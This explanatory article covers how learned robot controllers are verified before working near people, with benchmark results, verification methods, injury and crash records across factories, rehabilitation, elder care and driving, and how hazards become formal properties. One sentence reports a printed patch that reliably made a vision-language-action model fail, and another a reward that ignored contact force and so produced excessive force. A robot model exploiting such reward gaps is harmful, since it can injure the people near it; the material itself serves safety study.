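# Safety verification of learned robot controllers before they work near people: industrial arms, rehabilitation, elder care and automated driving

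## What a learned controller is and what verifying it means

A robot's controller is the software that turns sensor readings into commands for the motors. Verifying its safety means showing, before the robot works near people, that the robot's behaviour stays within stated limits. Engineers have traditionally written controllers as explicit rules and equations, which a colleague can check line by line. A learned controller instead uses a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically, from data or by trial and error, until the outputs score well on some measure.

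Learned controllers can handle tasks that nobody has managed to write rules for, such as grasping an unfamiliar object in a cluttered room. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists household assistants, autonomous vehicles and medical assistants among the uses now becoming feasible. All of these put a machine close to people, and a checker cannot establish that any of them is safe by reading the controller's weights.

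### The closed loop

When a robot arm hands a part to a worker, a camera and joint sensors measure where the worker's hand, the part and the arm are. The controller computes a small movement from these readings, the motors carry it out, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The worker moves too, partly in response to the arm. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller, machine and surroundings act on each other over time. An error in one cycle changes the readings on which the next command depends, so small errors can add up. Delay is also a risk, since a movement that was harmless when the camera took its picture may be harmful by the time the arm makes it.

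The loop usually has layers that run at different speeds. According to Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, most learned controllers issue target positions 5 to 50 times a second, and a conventional servo loop beneath them turns each target into motor torque up to 1,000 times a second. Large networks need 50 to 300 milliseconds per computation, so developers have them output a "chunk" of movements lasting half a second to two seconds, which the arm carries out while the network computes the next one. New camera images don't affect the part of the chunk that the arm executes. If the worker's hand enters the path in that time, only the servo loop responds, and it pushes harder the further the arm falls behind its target, until something moves or breaks or a torque limit trips.

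In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how much timing matters by adding controlled delays to existing networks in simulation. With a target moving at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate on one task from 71.5% to 40.5%. The target travels one centimetre in that time; a hand reaching out at a metre per second would travel ten. On another task, the same delay lowered the success rate less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. The experiment measured task success, not injury, but the network's weights were the same with and without the delay. A network that performs well on a fast computer may therefore perform badly on a slow one, and examining the network alone cannot settle whether the arm is safe.

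### Where the network sits and how it learns

Some robots use networks to perceive the scene and choose how to present an object, but leave the motion to conventional software. *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, 2026) describes a legged robot with an arm that passes tools to people. Networks detect the person, estimate the pose of the hand and generate pictures of ways to hold the tool. The system picks the picture closest to the person's actual hand and uses it to determine how to present the tool, and a conventional planner computes the motion. Seven of 85 handovers failed, meaning that the person could not use the object without, for example, regrasping it with both hands. The researchers traced each failure to a component: two to the hand estimate, two to the motion planner, two to a faulty alignment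 of three-dimensional shapes and one to an older module that supplies the grasp. Being able to trace failures this way is the main attraction of a modular design. However, even a planner that works correctly will move the tool to the wrong place if the hand estimate is wrong, and the robot's camera had the hand in view at the moment of handover in only 37 of the 85 cases.

A network can also plan the motion itself. In *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a small arm picks objects such as screws off a person's open palm. The network receives nine numbers (the gripper's position and velocity, and the hand's position) and outputs three, the distances to move along each axis. Conventional software converts these into joint angles. The policy in *Learning human-to-robot handovers through 3D scene reconstruction* (2025) instead maps a camera image, with hand and object marked out, directly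 to an arm movement and a decision whether to grasp. It produces no separate estimate of the distance to the hand that an engineer could check against a measurement. Networks that command motor torque directly are rare; Zhang and Deng mention a few, trained for walking.

Developers train these networks in two ways. In imitation learning, they record demonstrations and adjust the weights until the network reproduces them. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions, usually in simulation, and a formula called the reward scores the results. Many projects combine the two. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) describes a handover policy that was first trained to imitate a conventional planner while the simulated person held still, then trained with reinforcement learning once both the person and the robot moved. A vision-language-action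 model is a large network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot motions. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it on recorded robot motions. The largest collections hold more than a million recorded motions from dozens of robots.

The training method gives a first indication of where a controller may fail. Imitation learning doesn't teach it what to do in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, and reinforcement learning doesn't teach it to account for anything the reward formula leaves out.

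### Why a good average does not establish safety

The palm-picking network of Mulkana and colleagues is tiny by current standards. It has two layers of 256 units each and roughly 70,000 weights, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "slow down near the hand". Vision-language-action models have billions of weights. An inspector can run such a network on any input and record the output, but cannot infer from the weights what it will do on an untried input.

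Performance drops most on unfamiliar inputs. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language-action models in simulation under 22 kinds of disturbance, including blurred images, delayed commands and noisy position readings. Success rates fell from 79–97% under normal conditions to 40–63%. Blocking part of the camera view reduced success the most, to about a third of the normal rate, which matters for handovers because hands and objects often block the view. These drops are hard to predict from standard test results. Six released models that Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* scored within 1.6 percentage points of each other on standard simulated tasks, but 14.6 points apart when the camera, lighting, layout or starting position changed.

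Newer designs have narrowed the gap. In *M-WAM* (2026), raising the camera by five centimetres lowered the older models' scores by 39 to 57 points and the new model's by only 6.6. However, the experimenters recomputed the camera calibration after the move, which would not happen when a camera is knocked out of place on a factory floor. The system in *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) completed 95.8% of disturbed tasks, in a sample of about 120 cases judging by the paper's figures. This is a strong result for a machine that sorts objects, but without knowing what the failures look like, a failure rate of one in 24 does not show whether a machine is safe to touch people.

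Small changes to an input can also cause large changes in the output. In *DRIFT* (2026), a printed patch covering about 2% of a wrist camera's image reliably made a vision-language-action model fail at its task. The patch's designers had full access to the network, so a chance smudge on the lens is unlikely to do the same. But the result shows that nearly identical readings can't be assumed to produce nearly identical commands, as they reasonably can for many hand-written controllers.

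Another cause is the training objective. Mulkana and colleagues trained their network with several versions of the reward and set a limit of 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms, for contact force on the hand. When the reward covered only reaching the object, contact exceeded the limit in 52% of simulated runs. Adding a term for contact force reduced this to 13%, and adding further terms for smooth motion and smaller steps near the hand reduced it to 0.2%. The network trained only on reaching did what it was rewarded for, but its reward did not account for contact force.

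Success rates can omit hazards in the same way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored simulated runs against safety rules, such as keeping contact force under 200 newtons and not pushing neighbouring objects more than five millimetres. Fifteen controllers with success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks still broke at least one rule in 18–28% of runs. In kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one. Some of these violations are trivial, since moving a salt shaker six millimetres counts, and the scenes contained no people. GR00T-N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than that of the older OpenVLA-7B, but it kept to the rules in fewer runs (72.0% against 77.4%). A buyer who picks the model with the best success rate may therefore be picking the less safe one. In *SafeStage* (2026), a similar study of four controllers, 23.9% of all runs completed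 the task but violated a safety requirement.

### Four kinds of evidence

Verification checks whether a system satisfies a property, which is a precise statement about its behaviour that is either true or false, such as "the arm is at rest before a hand reaches it". Pezze and Young's software-testing textbook distinguishes verification from validation, which assesses whether the system meets people's actual needs and always involves human judgement. The distinction matters here because a controller can satisfy its property and still hurt people in ways the property doesn't cover. Methods for checking properties fall into four groups, much like the divisions in *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues.

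A **proof** shows that a property holds in every case that a mathematical description of the system allows, including cases nobody thought to test. One common technique computes all the states the machine can reach and checks that none of them is dangerous. These methods are hard to scale, and Manganaris and colleagues find that they have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, instead prove that a network conforms to the conventional controller it replaces. Their method so far covers one simple type of network and verifies only the software, so the physics of the arm must be checked with other tools.

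Falsification is a deliberate search for a case that breaks the property. One such case proves the property false, but finding none shows only that none turned up with that search and that much effort. Falsification needs far fewer assumptions than proof and works on networks of any size, so it is the natural first test for a large model.

Statistical testing estimates how often failures occur. Mulkana and colleagues ran 360 real handovers with twelve people, and contact force stayed below 10 newtons in all of them. If the trials were independent and typical of later use, we could be 95% confident that at most about 0.8% of handovers, or one in 120, would cause dangerous contact. At that limit, an arm that performs a thousand handovers per shift could still cause eight dangerous contacts per shift. The real bound is weaker because thirty trials with the same person are hardly independent.

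Run-time checking does part of the verification while the machine operates. A monitor compares the machine's behaviour with the property and halts the machine when a violation occurs or is about to occur. A safety layer checks each command from the network and replaces any it cannot show to be safe. These checks support a claim only about the condition they check, and only if the intervention comes in time and leads to a safe state, which the machine can enter and hold without harming anyone. Stopping is often enough for an arm on a workbench, but not for a car in the fast lane.

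### What every guarantee assumes

Each of these claims holds relative to a model of the machine, the sensors and the person. The safety layer of Mulkana and colleagues shows where the assumptions enter. It keeps the kinetic energy of the gripper under a budget of 0.30 joules by capping the commanded speed *v*:

½ *m v*² ≤ 0.30 J, so with *m* = 0.93 kg, *v* ≤ √(2 × 0.30 / 0.93) ≈ 0.80 m/s

The cap works regardless of what the network outputs, but it bounds the real energy only if the moving mass is 0.93 kilograms and the arm follows its commands. Doubling the mass doubles the energy at the same speed.

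How much force a given energy produces depends on the person. Mulkana and colleagues chose the budget by experiment, and their simulation represents the hand as a flat plate weighing half a kilogram. A hand resting on a table cannot move back as a free hand can, so the same energy may produce a higher force. People in the trials were told to be careful, and some shifted their hands slightly to help the gripper. They had reason to help, because in 30 separate reaching tests on the real arm, only half of the movements ended within a centimetre of the target. This inaccuracy is an example of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between behaviour in simulation and on the physical machine.

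Models of people are often simpler than their users may realise. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) starts with 8,672 recorded handovers between people and uses 1,281 movements from them to model the human giver. The researchers left out one pair because a participant was left-handed, and they represented hands as freely moving points without arms. These choices are sensible for a study of training methods, but a safety claim based on such a model would need further evidence before it covered a left-handed worker.

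### Four settings and the order of work

What the model must contain depends on where the machine works:

- Industrial arms share space with trained adults who perform known tasks, and stopping is usually safe.
- Rehabilitation robots and exoskeletons hold or move a patient's limbs, so contact is the purpose of the machine and cannot itself count as the hazard.
- Elder-care robots work in cluttered homes with frail people, some of whom may depend on the machine for support at the moment it stops.
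- Automated vehicles move at high speed among road users who never agreed to take part.

The order of work is much the same in all four fields. roboticlab.eu's *Introduction to Validation and Verification in Autonomy* uses car brakes as an example. The goal of sufficient braking under all conditions leads to requirements for redundancy and fault detection, then to the design and its validation. For a learned controller, the steps are as follows.

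1. **Hazards.** Engineers list the ways in which the machine could injure someone, including through faults, foreseeable misuse and correct operation in the wrong circumstances.
2. **Property.** They turn each hazard into a statement with numbers in it, such as a maximum force or a minimum distance, and state the operating domain, the conditions for which the claim is to hold.
3. **Proof or safety layer.** Where the network and the model are small enough, they prove the property for the closed loop. Otherwise they put a safety layer around the network and prove the property for that.
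4. **Tests.** They search for counterexamples and measure failure rates, in simulation and on the physical machine, and check whether the assumptions of step 3 hold there.
5. **Release decision.** Someone with the authority to refuse weighs the remaining risk and decides whether the machine may work near people, and under which restrictions. Retraining changes the weights, so any evidence about the old network lapses and the work resumes at step 3.

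## Injuries and accidents in the four settings

Engineers who list a robot's hazards can start from the injuries that similar machines have caused. The evidence ranges from decades of accident counts in factories to almost nothing in elder care, with small clinical trials in rehabilitation and a few closely investigated crashes in driving. For verification, it matters whether a learned controller commanded the motion and whether a check before deployment could have caught the fault. Injury databases rarely record either, so engineers have to infer both from the age and type of the machines and from descriptions of what happened.

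### Industrial robots

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counts deaths over the longest period. Layne searched the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers severe but mostly non-fatal injuries, using the reports that US employers must file when a worker goes into hospital or loses a body part or an eye. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) also includes minor injuries. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analyses a decade of official Korean accident records.

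| Data | Count | Most frequent events | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | A robot moving under its own power hit the worker (32) | Deaths whose description lacks the search words |
| US severe injuries, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents, 93 injuries | Finger amputations, fractures | Milder injuries; often the details of robot and task |
| Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | Contact with equipment (58%), overexertion (21%) | Most very large employers, the self-employed, injuries without a claim |
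| Korean accidents, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | Caught or crushed (52%), collision (36%) | Slow damage such as hearing loss |

At least 24 of the 41 workers died during maintenance. In 12 of the 17 cases where the description names the job, it was a small one, such as clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one investigation Layne recounts, a worker had climbed onto a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle. In another, a worker was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed them. In a third, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform struck the worker.

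The Korean accidents follow the same pattern. Maintenance accounts for 43% of them, installation or preparation for 11% and operation for 46%, but Lee and colleagues explain that the accidents during operation also involved abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. They attribute 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour, most often "access to dangerous places or parts". Such an accident could also count as a design fault, because a worker who can reach a moving arm has found a gap in the guarding. Lee and colleagues trace the unsafe behaviour to haste, fatigue and heavy workloads, but they infer these causes from accident reports.

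Most of the Ohio claims were for milder injuries, with 85% involving at most seven days off work, and many had little to do with how a robot moved. Overexertion (which includes lifting robot parts and repeatedly loading workpieces), falls and exposure to harmful substances make up 40% of the claims. The robot had no power in 19% of claims, and in another third the reviewers could not tell whether it did. Equipment or objects struck or trapped the worker in 41% of claims, which is a rough upper limit for the share that better control of the robot's motion could have prevented. The comparable share among the deaths is 78%. The two datasets differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but it makes sense that a robot arm's motion plays a larger part in more severe injuries.

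Stationary robots caused 54 of the 77 accidents that Sanders and colleagues studied. Those 54 accidents led to 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The 23 accidents with mobile robots mostly caused fractures of the legs and feet. The study therefore calls for collision avoidance that detects individual limbs. A system that reliably recognises a whole person in front of a camera may still miss a hand reaching in from the side.

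Ohio's claims fell by 51% over the twenty years, and those from manufacturing fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Suresh and colleagues think that newer safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they had no reliable employee numbers and could not calculate rates. A shrinking workforce or a move to self-insurance would also have reduced claims, and the pandemic may have lowered the 2020 count. US deaths did not fall, with 19 in the first half of Layne's period and 22 in the second. Companies worldwide were installing about eight times as many robots a year by the end of that period as at its start, so the risk per robot probably fell.

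None of the four studies identifies a learned controller as the cause of an injury, because the records do not describe the control software. Layne judges that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots, which repeat programmed movements. In Ohio, 34 claims (3.2%) involved "autonomous or automatic" robots, but this category includes automated guided vehicles, many of which follow fixed rules. Most of the data also predate any wide use of neural networks to command factory arms, so the number of injuries from learned controllers is probably close to zero, but nobody can confirm this from these records.

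Verification could still have prevented some of the deaths, but mostly by checking the safeguards rather than the controller that planned the motion. In a fenced cell, the property to verify is that the robot cannot move while anyone is inside, which depends on gate switches, presence sensors, the restart logic and the lock on the power supply. A check of the restart logic might have shown that one accidental sensor signal was enough to set the platform in motion. Such a proof assumes that the safeguards are in place and in use, so it does not protect a worker who enters through a gap in the fence or leaves the power on. For traditional robots, Layne recommends enforcing the guarded area and shutting off and locking the power before non-routine work.

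### Rehabilitation robots and exoskeletons

A rehabilitation robot touches the patient throughout the session, so its typical injuries come from pressure, friction and load. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2020) reviews trials of stationary gait robots, which move a patient's legs through a walking pattern while a harness carries part of the body weight. An adverse event is any unwanted medical effect, including a red patch of skin. Across 50 studies with 985 people, there were more than 169 device-related events, or about 17 per 100 people.

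This figure overstates how many patients had a problem, because some had several. Between 8% and 13% of the participants were affected. One device, the LokoHelp, accounts for 57 events among 22 users, mostly discomfort from the harness. Without it, the figure falls to about 12 per 100. The figure may also be an undercount, because the review could include only studies that mentioned adverse events, several descriptions were incomplete, and a rate per person does not account for some people training once and others dozens of times.

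More than half of the events affected skin and soft tissue: reddening, abrasions, bruises and open wounds under cuffs, straps and harnesses. Joint and muscle pain came next, followed by changes in blood pressure. Only three events were severe, including a broken shin. That patient, who had partial paralysis of the legs, had completed 18 half-hour sessions without unusual incident and complained of knee pain at the start of the nineteenth. A later scan showed low bone density, though not low enough to have ruled out the training. Bessler and colleagues suspect that poor alignment between the robot's joints and the patient's adds to the load on bones, joints and skin. This kind of harm can occur even when the robot follows its planned path exactly.

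Wearable exoskeletons, which patients use to walk across the floor, add the risk of falling. Rodríguez-Fernández, Lobo-Prat and Font-Llagunes (2021), in *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments*, found that only 36 of 87 clinical studies gave any information on adverse events. One study reported that three patients fell, two as they started to walk with crutches and one while moving between sitting and standing. The study attributed the third fall to "mechanical programming errors". This is the clearest case in the rehabilitation literature of a control fault that made a patient fall. The fault was in conventional software, since all 25 exoskeletons in the review used fixed thresholds to detect the phase of a step and start the next one.

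Fractures are the most serious recurring injury. The usual estimate is that 3.4% of exoskeleton users with a spinal cord injury break a bone during training. Gagnon, Escalona and colleagues (2018), in *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*, take this figure from a 2016 meta-analysis by Miller, Zimmermann and Herbert. According to *Device-Training for Individuals with Thoracic and Lumbar Spinal Cord Injury*, that analysis covered 14 studies with 111 people. If the estimate were a simple proportion, it would correspond to about four people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. The estimate is a reason to screen patients for weak bones, but it is far too imprecise to compare two devices or show that a new controller is safer than an old one.

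The cause of a fracture may remain unclear even when participants are closely observed. In the trial by Gagnon and colleagues, one of 14 participants turned out to have broken both heel bones after two familiarisation sessions and one training session. A physiotherapist had screened everyone beforehand and checked that they could stand for 30 minutes. The researchers name fragile bone and the impact of the heel on the floor as possible causes, without settling the question. *Safety and Feasibility of a Novel Exoskeleton for Locomotor Rehabilitation* describes another heel fracture, in a participant who had no feeling in either leg. The researchers could not establish when it happened or which of the devices in the trial was responsible. A safety claim can't rely on these patients to feel pain and stop, as healthy users would. *Overground robotic training effects on walking and secondary health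 conditions* cites work that again points to misaligned joints as a main cause of such fractures, particularly in weakened bone.

Adverse event counts for a device are more informative when compared with those for an alternative. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* (Rodríguez-Fernández, Lobo-Prat and colleagues, 2025) compared the ABLE exoskeleton, which powers the knees, with the passive leg braces that people with paraplegia commonly use. Ten people trained for ten sessions with each device, in random order. They had 17 adverse events with the exoskeleton and 31 with the braces, and nobody fell or broke a bone.

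The difference in events between the exoskeleton and the braces is smaller than it looks. Eight of the 31 events were hand and arm pain in one participant, who had arthritis in the thumb and asked for harder training with the braces. Clinicians attributed only two events to the exoskeleton and four to the braces. Some of the researchers work for the exoskeleton's manufacturer, and ten people are too few to detect a risk of one in a hundred. The trial still shows that training with a conventional aid also causes injuries, so a fair test of a robot should not require zero events. In one near miss, someone had set the leg supports to the wrong length and the motors could not straighten the patient's knees, but the exoskeleton helped the patient sit down.

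Newer studies have not filled the gaps. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies with 1,121 people and found mostly mild events and inconsistent reporting. The review also covers wrist-worn activity trackers, so the total is weak evidence about powered machines. *Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting* (Previnaire, Baillet and colleagues, 2026) included only 33 patients from three French hospitals.

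No injury in these rehabilitation studies can be traced to a learned controller. Checking the control software might have prevented the fall that followed the programming error. The skin damage and fractures are harder to address by verification, because engineers would have to prove something about the force inside a patient's leg. They would need a model of how the machine fits the body and how strong the bone is, and both differ from patient to patient.

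### Elder-care robots

None of the injury counts described so far has a category for elder care. The worker databases exclude residents by design, since a person who falls in a nursing home while using a robot is not at work. Care staff are covered, but Suresh and colleagues list only 12 claims from health care and social assistance in twenty years, out of 1,076. This sector includes hospitals, and the study does not report how many of the 12 happened in elder care or what the robots were doing. The 12 claims averaged about $24,000 each, against $7,700 overall, though with so few cases one or two bad injuries could explain the difference.

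Residents' injuries might appear in medical device databases instead. The United States has one, MAUDE, but Europe had no equivalent in operation when Bessler and colleagues wrote in 2020. These databases help only where a regulator treats the machine as a medical device, which may exclude a robot that fetches objects or keeps a resident company. An injury at home may be recorded only in a doctor's file.

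The lack of recorded injuries is weak evidence of safety because few people have used such robots for a long time. Data on home use are also scarce. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, a randomised trial of exoskeletons at home, participants used the device for a mean of 86 minutes a week. At that rate, a hundred users would produce about 7,500 hours of use in a year, roughly as much as two factory arms that each run two shifts a day. Elder-care robots may see more use than exoskeletons, but a few small pilots without an injury would not rule out a risk that is unacceptable across thousands of homes.

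Nobody can say how many elder-care injuries involve a learned controller, or whether verification would have prevented them. The nearest evidence comes from rehabilitation, where most serious cases involve frail bones, insensitive skin or falls while standing up. Many older people have the same weaknesses and would use a robot without a therapist beside them. The rehabilitation evidence is a reasonable basis for listing hazards in elder care, but not for estimating a failure rate.

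### Automated driving

There are fewer road accidents involving automated vehicles than factory injuries, but investigators have reconstructed some of them to fractions of a second. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The reports do not include miles driven, so they are not enough to tell whether these vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers.

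On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

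About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software recognised the danger. A rule then held back hard braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. By the end of that second it was too late. The car was travelling at roughly 20 metres per second, and a simple calculation shows how much room there had been. With firm braking at 7 metres per second squared:

distance at first detection ≈ 20 × 5.6 = 112 m  
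stopping distance = *v*² / (2*a*) = 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 m

Even braking 1.2 seconds before impact, from 24 metres away, would have cut the impact speed to about 8 metres per second. The NTSB named the inattention of the safety driver, who was looking at a phone, as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers. Uber kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off while its own system was driving.

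A learned component very probably contributed, since object classification software generally relies on trained networks. But the unstable classification became deadly because of two hand-written rules, one that erased the object's history and one that delayed the brakes. Engineers could have specified a requirement that doesn't depend on the object's class, such as that the car brakes in time for anything solid moving into its lane. A test with an object whose class keeps changing would have shown that the car violated this requirement. Engineers can run this kind of check without proving anything about the network's weights, as long as they assume the network may be wrong.

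In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Engineers from the consultancy Exponent, whose findings Cruise's law firm published in January 2024, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which the car was supposed to clear the lane. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the accident, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

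The car pulled over to the roadside, as its designers intended after a minor crash. They had treated the roadside as a safe state, but here pulling over was the worst available choice because the car had to drive over a person to get there. A proof that the car always reaches the roadside after a collision would have succeeded but missed this hazard. Verification needed to show that the car stays where it is after any contact until it or a person has established that nobody is underneath. It is unclear from public accounts how much of the car's wrong assessment came from a neural network and how much from conventional code.

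More recent federal investigations concern vehicles in much wider use. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. It opened a second investigation in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. Those reports included 23 injuries. Tesla describes recent versions of the system as a single network that turns camera images into driving commands, which makes it the closest match to a learned controller among the systems in this section. A human driver is responsible for supervising it, so each crash also involves a person who didn't intervene in time.

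Waymo's driverless cars came under investigation in the same month, after one drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Schools in Austin, Texas, reported similar violations, including some that happened after Waymo had updated its software to correct the fault. Waymo, a sister company of Google, issued a recall in December 2025. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour before contact.

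The school bus cases illustrate what verification could achieve. Every state has a version of the rule that a car must not pass a stopped school bus showing flashing red lights, and the rule is short enough for engineers to express as a property. They could prove that a planner obeys it whenever the car detects the bus. They would need testing to assess whether the cameras and networks recognise every such bus, including in glare or half hidden behind a truck. The repeated violations in Austin also show why a correction needs the same tests as the original software.

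### What the record means for formal checks

The factory record is a weak argument for proving properties of neural networks. Most of the deaths involved programmed machines, and even a perfectly verified network would not have kept a worker from entering a live cell, straining their back or falling from a ladder. A company with limited time for safety work should first establish that its robots stop, stay stopped and cannot restart while someone is within reach. These functions are also easier to verify than a neural network because they involve only a few switches and states, and no camera images.

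But the low numbers come largely from robots that worked behind fences. As long as a fence keeps people away, the controller can command any movement without hurting anyone, so people get hurt mainly when they go inside. A learned arm that hands parts to a worker has no fence to protect the worker from a bad command, and its everyday motion becomes a hazard. We can therefore infer little about future injury rates from past ones. The Ohio data probably add little evidence about such arms. Suresh and colleagues classify 76% of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but their definition covers joint tasks such as welding and material handling, and the claims go back to 2001, so many of these machines were probably ordinary arms that a worker loaded by hand.

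The driving cases are stronger evidence of the need for verification, because software decisions contributed to serious harm in them. In Tempe and San Francisco, the step that led to death or injury came when the software followed a fixed rule to act on an uncertain judgement about the scene. A verifier who checked only the network, or who checked the rule but assumed perfect perception, would have missed how these accidents happened. Verification has to cover the network and the rule together, including cases where the perception is wrong.

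Better records would make it possible to revisit this assessment once learned controllers are common. Washington State's investigators still find robot accidents by searching for keywords, and a standard classification would help, according to *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, an article from NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety. Suresh and colleagues suggest that injury reports include the robot's model number. A model number is not enough for learned controllers, since two robots of the same model may run different networks. A report should also state whether a network commanded the motion, which version was running, and whether a safety layer intervened.

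## Turning a hazard into a property that can be checked

A hazard such as "the arm hits the worker's hand" is too vague to prove or test. It doesn't specify how near the hand may come, how fast the arm may move or how soon it has to react. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, therefore puts writing checkable requirements before training, planning and safety filters. For an arm that hands parts to a worker at a bench, the requirement might be "whenever a hand is nearer than 0.5 m, the arm is at rest within 0.3 s". Engineers have to make several decisions to write such a requirement, and a mistake in any of them carries over into every later proof and test.

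### Hazards, operating domain and safe state

Engineers usually begin with a workshop. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, describes the procedure under ISO 12100, the basic international standard for machine risk assessment. People who know the machine go through a checklist of hazard types, such as moving parts, stored energy, noise and poor visibility. They consider start-up, fault-finding and dismantling as well as normal operation. Someone who repairs the robots should take part, since most of the US workers in Layne's count of robot deaths died during maintenance. For each hazard, *Physical AI* recommends recording who or what the machine could harm, which conditions trigger the harm, which signals would reveal it, and how severe it would be.

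Checklists are better at finding dangerous parts than dangerous combinations of working parts. To find these combinations, analysts can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. In the version that *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts to reinforcement learning, analysts define the losses to prevent, draw the control loop, identify commands that would be unsafe in some situation, work out why the controller might issue them, and derive requirements. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a robot that works beside patients, and adds that analysts can word these requirements so that others can test them.

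The handover arm can hit a hand that arrives in the middle of a chunk of precomputed movements, even when every part works correctly. A chunk lasts longer than the 0.3 seconds allowed for stopping, so another component has to interrupt it. Writing down the time limit reveals the need for this component before anyone has trained a network.

A household robot may receive tasks that nobody considered in a workshop. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a language model analyses each spoken command before the robot acts. The model fills in a twelve-cell grid that pairs the task, the environment and the user with physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. The system then derives conditions to monitor while the robot works. This is quicker than a workshop, but if the model overlooks a hazard, the monitoring probably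 won't cover it either.

Engineers next define the operating domain. Lundteigen's list of machine limits is a good start: who uses the machine and with what training, who else may be nearby, where people stand, which misuse is foreseeable, how often the machine needs servicing, and what temperature, humidity and dust it must tolerate. For a learned controller, engineers should add anything that could make the network's inputs unlike its training data, such as lighting, camera position, gloves and the range of objects. The limits need to be measurable so that a technician can check them. For example, the lighting limit could be 300 to 1,000 lux at the bench instead of "normal" light.

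Engineers also have to choose the safe state and specify more than "the arm stops". DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide by the German Social Accident Insurance to the main standard for machine safety controls, lists what the specification of a safety function must contain. The list includes the triggering event, the reaction, the permitted response time, the machine's behaviour when the power fails and the conditions for a restart. An arm without brakes may sink onto a hand below it when it loses power. A reset button must work by a change in its signal, so that nobody can defeat it by jamming it down. Stopping is the wrong reaction once the arm has pinned a hand against the bench, so the specification needs a separate rule for that case, such as letting the worker push the arm away.

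Finally, the numbers in the property imply an assumption about people. If the arm moves at up to 0.5 metres per second and takes 0.3 seconds to stop, it travels at most 0.15 metres in that time. This leaves 0.35 metres for the hand:

maximum hand speed = (0.5 m − 0.5 m/s × 0.3 s) / 0.3 s ≈ 1.17 m/s

If the hand moves faster than the assumed speed, it can reach the arm before the arm has stopped. The assumption belongs in the specification next to the property, where somebody can question it.

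### The property as a formula

Signal temporal logic is a notation for requirements on measured quantities that change over time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give its full definition. A formula compares signals with thresholds and combines the comparisons with "not", "and", "if … then" and operators for time. The operator G means "always", and F with an interval means "at some moment within this interval". The property for the arm becomes:

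G ( *d* < 0.5 m → F[0, 0.3 s] *v* ≤ 0.02 m/s )

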